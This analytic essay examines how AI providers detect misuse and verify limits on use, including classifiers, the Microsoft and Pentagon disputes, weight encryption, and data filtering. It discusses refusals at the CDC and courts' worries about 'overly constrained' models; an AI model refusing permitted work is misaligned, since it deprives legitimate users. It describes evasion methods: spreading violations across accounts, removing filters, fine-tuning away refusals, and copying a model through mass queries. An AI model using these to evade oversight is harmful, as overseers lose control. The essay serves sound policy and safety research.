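A provider reviews far fewer innocent users if it looks at accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose the conversations come from a million accounts with ten each, and ten of these accounts are responsible for all 100 violations. The provider reviews an account only if it has at least three alerts in a day. The ten bad accounts will almost certainly reach that threshold. If false alarms fall at random, an honest account's chance of reaching it is about 120 × 0.001³, or 1 in 8 million. The provider therefore reviews about one honest account every eight days, and nearly 99% of its reviews are justified.

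But false alarms tend to cluster in certain accounts. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may set off the same classifier every day. If 100 honest accounts do such work and half of their conversations raise an alert, about 95 of them will reach three alerts. The provider then reviews about 105 accounts a day, of which ten are bad. That is still ten times better than before, and it requires far fewer reviewers.

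The rule fails if the violations are spread out. If 100 accounts commit one violation each, three alerts will almost never fall on the same account, and the provider will miss nearly all the violations. According to Anthropic, one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Other misusers split a job across sessions or across different companies' services, which is even harder to follow.

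False alerts are easier to handle for a single operator with a narrow purpose. If an emergency department sees 200 patients a day, makes one request per patient, and has a scope filter that wrongly flags 2.1% of requests, someone has to review about four false alerts a day, which a hospital can manage. Its own staff would be well suited to this because they can check whether the patient was really there.

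### What the 2026 misuse reports contain

Anthropic's 2026 report attributes many of its discoveries to internal investigations but gives little detail about what prompted them. It is clearer about some cases. In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, the company investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Outside tips led to two other discoveries. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner told Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI told it about fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

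The report seldom says how long misuse had gone on before anyone noticed, but some cases include a minimum:

- An operator in China ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026.
- A researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals for several weeks, over thousands of messages, on Claude's weaker models.
- A hacker who targeted European political parties worked for a month on stolen API keys.
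- Operators whom Anthropic links to the Chinese company Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to copy Claude's abilities into their own models.

The last of these peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so a provider won't always stop even high-volume use quickly. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives an unusually clear timeline of one case. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI banned the account, but the campaign had already gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are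 targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of banned accounts, but not how the company first found them or how long they had been active.

Providers have repeatedly learned a user's purpose because the user revealed it. A scam worker in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". A buyer in Moscow told suppliers that some magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. His individual requests to Claude looked mundane, but he also had Claude write briefings to his director that described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. Investigators can't count on such disclosures, and an insurer that submits only medical histories would not reveal its purpose this way.

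When users say less, providers need evidence from outside the conversation. The dating-app instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October. One of these fronts claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Russian operatives appeared to control it, but its local employees apparently did real research in good faith. Anyone who sampled their work would have found it consistent with the declared purpose.

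The reports don't show how much misuse the companies missed. Anthropic calls its cases the most notable rather than typical, and it admits some failures, including a surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. But the total number of cases is unknown, so the detection rate can't be calculated from the reports. Outside tips could allow a rough estimate. If independent investigators found 20 campaigns and the provider had already banned 15 of them, its detection rate for campaigns of that kind would be around 75%. A provider could also plant test violations and count how many its monitors catch. Anthropic's report gives neither figure, so an outsider can't tell whether a year with few cases means little misuse or weak detection.

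Detection can also come too late to stop the misuse. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on local computers with a different model, so the ban did not affect it.

### The privacy objection

Monitoring exposes the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong in order to find a few who have. In the example above, staff who reviewed every alert would read about 10,000 harmless conversations a day. In a hospital, these would include the medical records of patients who never agreed to be part of a search for misuse. The people exposed may not even be the provider's customers. Anthropic found that several Chinese AI companies had fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names,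 email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people who did not know this was happening.

A provider that stores transcripts to detect misuse may later want to use them for training or marketing. The hospital would then need some way to verify that the provider uses them only for the declared purpose.

Defenders of monitoring correctly point out that software does nearly all of the reading. Account-level rules also reduce the number of people whose conversations reach a human reviewer, though the reviewer then reads much more about each of them. Summaries like Clio's reduce users' exposure further, and differential privacy can put a limit on it, but it also hides lone misusers.

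Anthropic mainly argues that not retaining data is worse. The platform that served the virologists used a zero-data-retention service, in which the provider does not store the content of requests, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through such services after the ban. Anthropic concludes that offering advanced biological abilities safely will require both data retention and evidence of who users are and where they work. For viruses and toxins, this seems right to me, or at least hard to avoid.

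The case for monitoring is weaker for emergency triage, because the likely misuse is less dangerous and the records are more personal. A hospital could run the summarising software itself and send only the results to the provider or a regulator, but the hospital would then be producing the evidence used to check its own conduct.

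## What can be verified when the provider may not look at the customer's data?

Anthropic and OpenAI can catch misuse of their chatbots because they can usually read what people send. But many large customers buy cloud services or AI models on the condition that the provider will not look at their data, for example to protect a hospital's patients or an army's operations. The provider must then judge how the customer uses the service from the provider's own business records, or from monitoring software on a network that the provider's staff may be unable to see. Microsoft relied on its business records when it investigated Israel's defence ministry in 2025. OpenAI says that its software can check how its models are used on the Pentagon's classified networks.

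### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft supplies Israel's Ministry of Defense with software, AI services such as translation, and storage and computing on Azure, its cloud platform. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) responded to reports that the Israeli military was using this technology to target civilians in Gaza. The company had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, the reviewers found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people there, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. The reviews didn't cover what customers do with Microsoft's software on their own servers or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds, which Microsoft said it can't see.

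A joint investigation by the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that, according to intelligence sources, the unit had concluded that its own systems could not hold the calls of a whole population. It also reports that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

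Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, it announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. As in the first review, nobody opened the ministry's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specified storage and AI services but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

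The records supported the allegation, but they had not led anyone at Microsoft to make it. At 64 kilobits per second, a standard telephony rate, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 400 million hours of calls. It could instead hold about 5 million hours of drone video at 5 megabits per second, and the storage bill would look the same. The unit had reportedly been using Azure for this since 2022, so the bills presumably existed when the first reviewers reported in May. Once the Guardian had named a unit, a country and a kind of data, the investigators knew which bills to look for and how to interpret them.

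Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not obtain under its privacy commitments. Detection therefore depended on people willing to talk to journalists. If another customer stored similar recordings and nobody talked, Microsoft would see much the same invoices and have no reason to suspect anything. Still, a company that opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation could not credibly promise confidentiality to a hospital, which is a good argument for not opening them.

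Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed. The company announced five follow-up steps: closer review before it signs national-security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' security clearances abroad, periodic reviews of its policies, more guidance for staff, and new ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously. None of these steps gives Microsoft a new technical way to see what customers do. The last may be the most useful, since employees who work with a customer can know things that don't appear on invoices.

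According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Berger notes that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up the data before the cut-off and the military had lost no operational capability. Microsoft enforced its terms and stopped contributing to the programme, but it probably did not stop the surveillance. If the data moved, Microsoft can no longer monitor the programme even through storage bills.

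### Two limits and "all lawful purposes"

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025, it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, many heavily redacted, which became public through a lawsuit.

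Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the public dispute over these two limits. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that those who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans.

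Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept. Amodei publicly refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". Congress created that label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage national security systems. OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement the same day. In May, DW reported that the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven companies, not including Anthropic, for its classified networks.

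Anthropic had no way to check whether the two limits at the centre of this fight were being followed as promised. The monitoring in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records risk scores for prompts but can't block anything, unlike the classifiers on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The district court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

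### OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify"

OpenAI claims to have a better arrangement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The model runs only in the cloud, inside a "safety stack" of protective software that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI says this setup, including classifiers that it runs and updates, will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though OpenAI had just won the business his company had lost.

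#### What the classifiers see

If OpenAI's classifiers read every prompt and answer, and the results reach OpenAI, the company knows far more than Anthropic did. The public can't tell whether OpenAI receives the results. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the amended contract of 27 February. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but it is still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

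Even a classifier that reads everything may lack the facts that decide whether a request crosses a red line. For example, an analyst might ask for everywhere a phone was last month. This is ordinary intelligence work if the phone belongs to a foreign spy, but it may be the surveillance that the agreement forbids if the owner is an American protester. The prompt may contain only the phone number, while the owner's nationality and any court order are in other files. OpenAI could require analysts to enter both, but it would then be trusting what they entered.

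OpenAI's cleared engineers could ask questions, which a classifier can't do. The amended contract allows the company to send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help government staff use the system. The disclosed passages, as The Intercept describes them, don't require the engineers to inspect anything. Asking questions can also create distrust. An Anthropic executive once asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. A Pentagon memo later listed this among the reasons to distrust the company, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

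"Independently" is therefore too strong a word, and "with the customer's permission" would be more accurate. OpenAI's staff need government clearances, its software runs on a network the government controls access to, and it may be unable to show outsiders what it finds.

#### Whether cloud-only use rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on or near the weapon (edge deployment), and that its agreement covers only the cloud. This is largely right for steering, because a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres while it waits two seconds for a distant server to reply, and an enemy can jam the connection.

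A two-second delay hardly matters when the military chooses a target before launch. A model in the cloud could search images, rank targets and send coordinates to a drone, which would fly the rest of the way using a small onboard program. The model could even write that program, and OpenAI's classifiers could not monitor it once it was on the drone. The surveillance platform in Mali kept running after Anthropic's ban for the same reason. The Intercept cites press reports that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran, and that fully autonomous drones already fly with machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. These reports don't show OpenAI's model directing a weapon, but together they make it easy to imagine the work being split between cloud and drone.

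The contract is also narrower than the red line. Under the wording OpenAI published, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A verifier would first have to know what Pentagon policy requires in the case at hand. OpenAI says that the contract ties use to today's laws and policies even if they change later. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but not for the policies on human control.

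#### What "intentionally" does

Two days after announcing the agreement, OpenAI published an additional clause that prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The prohibition covers "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

The word "intentionally" makes a breach depend on someone's state of mind, which Tschantz and colleagues showed that an auditor often can't determine from a log. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer profiles 300 Americans, the log shows the profiles but not whether the analyst wanted them. Foreign intelligence inevitably collects information about some Americans, so without the word a great many ordinary searches might be breaches. However, the clause does not appear to cover one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude could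 end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

The mention of commercial data is an improvement, because purchases leave invoices and contracts that an investigator could examine. The Pentagon also assured OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This is probably the easiest of the promises to check, because it depends on who holds an account and not on the user's intent. Checking accounts would still miss an analyst elsewhere in the Pentagon who ran searches as a favour to the NSA.

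#### What OpenAI can do about a breach

OpenAI names only one remedy for a breach, terminating the contract. The company would need to be confident of its evidence, which might be classified, and termination would end whatever monitoring it had. The Pentagon would lose a supplier, much as the Israeli ministry did, but it might continue with one of the six other companies that could take over the work.

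OpenAI says it has full control over the safety stack, so it could presumably take the milder step of making the system refuse a particular kind of request. In two of the documents The Intercept received, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise refusals. Both parties say these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract contains no such provision. A contract could also let the provider suspend service to a single unit, as Microsoft did, or report a suspected breach to an inspector with clearance. OpenAI mentions neither option in its announcement, though the blacked-out section may cover them.

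### The government's case against vendor limits

Hegseth argued mainly that elected officials and the country's laws decide how the military fights, and he saw limits beyond the law as a company's attempt to "seize veto power" over operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The Pentagon also denied wanting what Anthropic feared. WFMD quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon has put some of this in writing. The Commercial Dispatch reports that one company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. On this view, Anthropic's limits would add little protection and much uncertainty.

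Uncertainty about what a system will do is a serious concern for military commanders. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, the company's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. An officer under missile attack can't wait for a company's answer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves commanders unsure what the system will do.

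Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped this argument because Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. The government still argued that a new version might contain hidden changes. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests can miss such changes, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

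A model can also fail a user without any interference from its maker, by refusing tasks it was trained to refuse. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt, but a similar refusal during a battle could be disastrous. This is the government's best argument, though it applies to every trained model, not only to one whose maker insists on two contractual limits.

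The government's concern conflicts with verification, because a provider that can observe use and block some of it has some power over operations, while a provider without that power must take the customer's word for how the system is used. If OpenAI does run and update classifiers on the Pentagon's traffic, it has a more active presence there than Anthropic ever had. Perhaps the Pentagon trusts OpenAI more, or the classifiers can do less than the announcement suggests.

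### Two rulings that both stand

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under those laws to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March 2026, won the first in August and lost the second in September.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on adversaries who might sabotage national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
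| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the government by 2 to 1 |
| Why Hegseth acted, according to the court | Mainly to punish Anthropic for public criticism | A reasonable concern about security, not retaliation |
| Effect | Strikes down this designation, the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including when contractors supply it |

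Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not the saboteur the law describes. She relied partly on the Pentagon's behaviour. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. But her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

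The appeals court was more deferential. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk in its systems. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

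The two courts disagree about the government's motives, but their orders are compatible. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its information systems, but it may not stop a company that makes aircraft parts for the military from using Claude in its unrelated civilian business. The President's ban on use by other agencies is void.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The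 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The September ruling weakens the bargaining position of any provider that wants the power to verify limits on military AI, because the Pentagon may treat a refusal to drop limits as a security risk. Neither court had to decide whether anyone can verify such limits.

### Who could check a classified network

Google employees warned their chief executive in a letter that the company's AI might be used harmfully without their knowledge because the work is classified, the Miami Herald reported. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the Pentagon has the data to monitor many of its AI systems, because their makers keep the workings secret. It adds that Congress and the public often can't see whether military use stays within the rules.

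An inspector with a security clearance who answers to neither the provider nor the unit using the system could verify its use better than either. Claude Gov's risk scores show that monitoring software can produce useful records inside a classified network without sending anything to the provider. If 1 prompt in 10,000 breaks a limit, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including a violation, so the inspector would do better to start with the highest-scoring prompts. For each suspicious prompt, the inspector could look up the nationality and legal authority, which aren't available to a classifier. The inspector could also plant test violations to measure the software's detection rate, and publish only the totals.

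Such an inspection would cover only systems that keep these scores. Reflection, one of the seven companies with an agreement for classified networks, makes open-source models. The Pentagon could run such a model on its own machines without any monitoring software from the provider.

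## Can a model be limited to one task, and does the limit survive fine-tuning?

If an operator runs a model on its own machines and sends no data back to the provider, the provider can restrict its use only through limits supplied with the model. These range from a licence term to a model that never learned to do anything but the permitted task. They differ mostly in how hard they are to remove, because whoever controls a machine can read, change or delete anything on it that isn't encrypted.

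Most of these limits restrict the tasks a model can do, which isn't quite the same as restricting the purposes it's used for. Even if a triage model can only score urgency, an insurer could use its scores to price policies. A task limit rules out only uses that need some other ability. For example, someone could still use a number-plate reader that can't recognise faces to track a former partner's car.

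### Licences, instructions and filters

A licence is the weakest limit because it changes nothing in the software. A provider can publish weights under terms that prohibit certain uses or permit only one, but it has to discover a breach before it can sue the operator. A hospital that agreed to "emergency triage only" would probably comply to protect its reputation. An insurer that got the weights from a former hospital employee may never have accepted any terms. Many open-source licences, including the widely used MIT and Apache licences, don't restrict the purpose of use.

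Providers can also write the limit into the instructions that a language model receives before each request, or train the model to keep to it. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call this "scoping", which means that the model should answer requests that belong to its job and refuse all others. They compared prompts, fine-tuning and other training methods on three model families and concluded that scoping is possible. The wording of the limit seems to matter little. *ScopeBench* gave agents the same boundary either in casual language or as a formal brief with numbered rules, and the overall violation rate differed by only 0.4 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more, so a provider would gain more by switching models than by rewriting the rules.

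An operator that controls the machine can delete written instructions in seconds, since they are ordinary text. It can remove a filter that came with the model almost as easily, by running the model without it. The same filter is much stronger on the provider's server, where the operator can't remove it. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is harder to remove than instructions or a filter on the operator's own machine, because it changes the weights and the operator has to alter the model to undo it.

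### Switched-off features and no-fly zones

Software companies often ship one program to every customer and use settings or licence keys to control which features each customer gets. A hospital's copy might include an insurance module that stays off, and some police software contains dormant face recognition. An operator with full control of the machine can change the setting or alter the code that checks it. The provider can also switch the feature on later with an update, so an inspection at the time of purchase is weak evidence that the feature will still be off a year later. Leaving a feature's code out of the customer's copy is safer than switching it off.

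Time locks work similarly. The program checks the date and stops after the licence expires. If it relies on the machine's own clock, the operator can keep the program running by setting the clock back.

DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, introduced a location lock for its consumer drones, called geofencing, in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, and if it was in or near one, the app warned the pilot and the drone refused to enter. Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones* lists airports, power plants and government buildings such as the White House among the protected places, along with temporary zones around emergencies such as wildfires.

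This was a fairly good limit for a consumer product. It worked in ordinary use, and an inspector could test it by buying a drone and flying it towards the edge of a zone. An owner could have defeated it by altering the software or feeding the drone a false position, but most had no reason to try. Its main weakness as a check on purpose was that location is only a proxy, so the drone couldn't distinguish someone filming aircraft for fun from an engineer inspecting runway lights.

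DJI itself withdrew the limit in the United States. From 13 January 2025, an update replaced its own maps with those of the Federal Aviation Administration and turned the no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots get an alert but can keep flying. DJI (2025) described this as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators". It had made the same change in the UK and several EU countries in 2024.

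DJI's stated reason was that it had built the system voluntarily when drone rules were sparse. Regulators had since mapped their own zones, and Remote ID, which lets authorities identify and monitor drones in flight, had made enforcement easier. In effect, DJI stopped blocking flights into restricted zones and left the authorities to detect them. In a statement quoted by Newsshooter, DJI also said the system had "always been an educational – not an enforcement – tool", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it had kept drones out of restricted airspace.

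Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* says DJI made the change days after one of its drones hit a firefighting aircraft over California, and that hundreds of sensitive sites might now need their own defences. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* says DJI may have been reacting to US import restrictions, but that its motive is unclear.

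An inspector who certified the limit on a DJI drone in December 2024 would have been wrong a month later, once the owner had connected the app to the internet and installed an update that removed the limit without anyone having to bypass it. A limit on a device lasts only as long as the company that controls the updates wants to keep it, so a verifier has to check again after each update.

### Weights that open only on approved devices

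A provider can encrypt the triage model's weights so that they can be read only with a key, and place that key inside a protected part of each approved device, such as a secure enclave. The device decrypts the weights there and returns only the scores. If the insurer copies the encrypted file from the hospital's server, it can't run or fine-tune the model, because both require the decrypted weights. The AI chips in a data centre could have similar protection.

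The hospital still controls everything outside the protected part. It can type an insurance applicant's history into the device, or let the insurer's staff use it at night. A skilled attacker with physical access to the device may manage to extract the key. The insurer could also do without the weights by having the device score many medical histories and training its own model to give the same answers. The operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba copied Claude's abilities in roughly this way, through 151 million exchanges.

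A cap on volume would slow that kind of copying. If the device accepts 200 patients a day, about what a busy emergency department needs, collecting 100,000 answers takes 500 days even if no real patient uses it.

Hospitals may dislike such devices because they can't examine the weights for errors, and because the triage model stops working if the provider goes bankrupt and nobody renews the keys. But no other limit that a provider can add to a finished model blocks both copying and retraining.

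### Models that lack the other ability

The most thorough way to stop a model from doing something is to keep it from learning how. The simplest way to do this is to train a small model on one kind of data, such as admission forms and urgency scores. For a language model, developers can instead remove a subject from the text used in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which the model gains most of its knowledge.

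In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the pipeline a classifier then selected which of them to discard. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The resulting models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), did much worse on tests of the removed subject than models trained without filtering, but equally well on unrelated tests.

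In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, the word fragments that language models process, instead of whole documents. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering slightly reduced its knowledge of biology but did not reduce its performance in other sciences or the humanities.

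A different approach is to collect the unwanted knowledge in one part of the network, then delete that part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology change only a reserved portion of the weights. After training, they set that portion to zero. The method needs about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge, but it is less sensitive to labelling mistakes because knowledge from unlabelled biology text also tends to end up in the reserved portion.

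*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules. The main experiment used four, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A single training run therefore allows 16 combinations, and a provider could give a hospital the virology module and leave out the rest. But the provider has to delete the unwanted modules before delivery. When Roland and colleagues turned a disabled module back up to full strength, its ability returned completely, so an operator that received the whole file could do the same.

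Removal is also a matter of degree. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, their model still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. With conventional filtering, the figure was 85%. In small models, much of this remaining ability is general skill with language. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

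Limiting a model to a declared purpose is hard mainly because permitted and forbidden uses often need the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly. A provider could plausibly sell a translation model that knows no medicine. But a triage model needs the same medical knowledge that an underwriter wants, so the provider can't remove it.

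### How refusals fare under fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that a little further training can undo a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make a model answer harmful requests. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) later described the safety training of the time as fragile and easy to remove.

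Developers responded with safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented a method called TAR and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such claims much more broadly. They subjected 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a badly degraded model is of little use to an attacker. All 21 models reached a score above 0.74, including five that their developers had specially hardened. In preliminary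 tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

TAR lowered the worst score of one Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any tampering, the hardened model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. The defences did better against a weak attack that used little retraining and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this case, it cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect an operator that fine-tunes carelessly, since even harmless training data made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

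*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a newer defence, PATCHER, which trains a model to stay safe under much longer simulated attacks than earlier methods used. The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three sets of harmful training data. After retraining on each set, the PATCHER model complied with 18%, 37% and 71% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 56%, 70% and 76% for a model with ordinary safety training. PATCHER therefore helped a lot against one set and hardly at all against another, and an operator can choose which data to train on. In the same tests, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, at 91% to 97%.

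Defences that work by slowing retraining may never be a complete fix. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) derives theoretical limits on these defences and suggests that researchers look to cryptography and changes in model architecture instead.

### How missing knowledge fares

Adding knowledge that a model never acquired is harder than removing a refusal, because the operator has to teach it to the model. Leaving knowledge out of training is usually compared with unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject.

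| Test | Largest model (parameters) | What was missing | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Returned after 92 million tokens, against 13 million after unlearning |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Needed 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
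| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | About 0.5 million tokens restored little in the largest models |

These are large improvements on refusal training, but the tests used little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion on which they trained the model. Roland and colleagues chose their fine-tuning budget to represent an attacker with few resources, and they expect more data or computation to partly restore the missing abilities.

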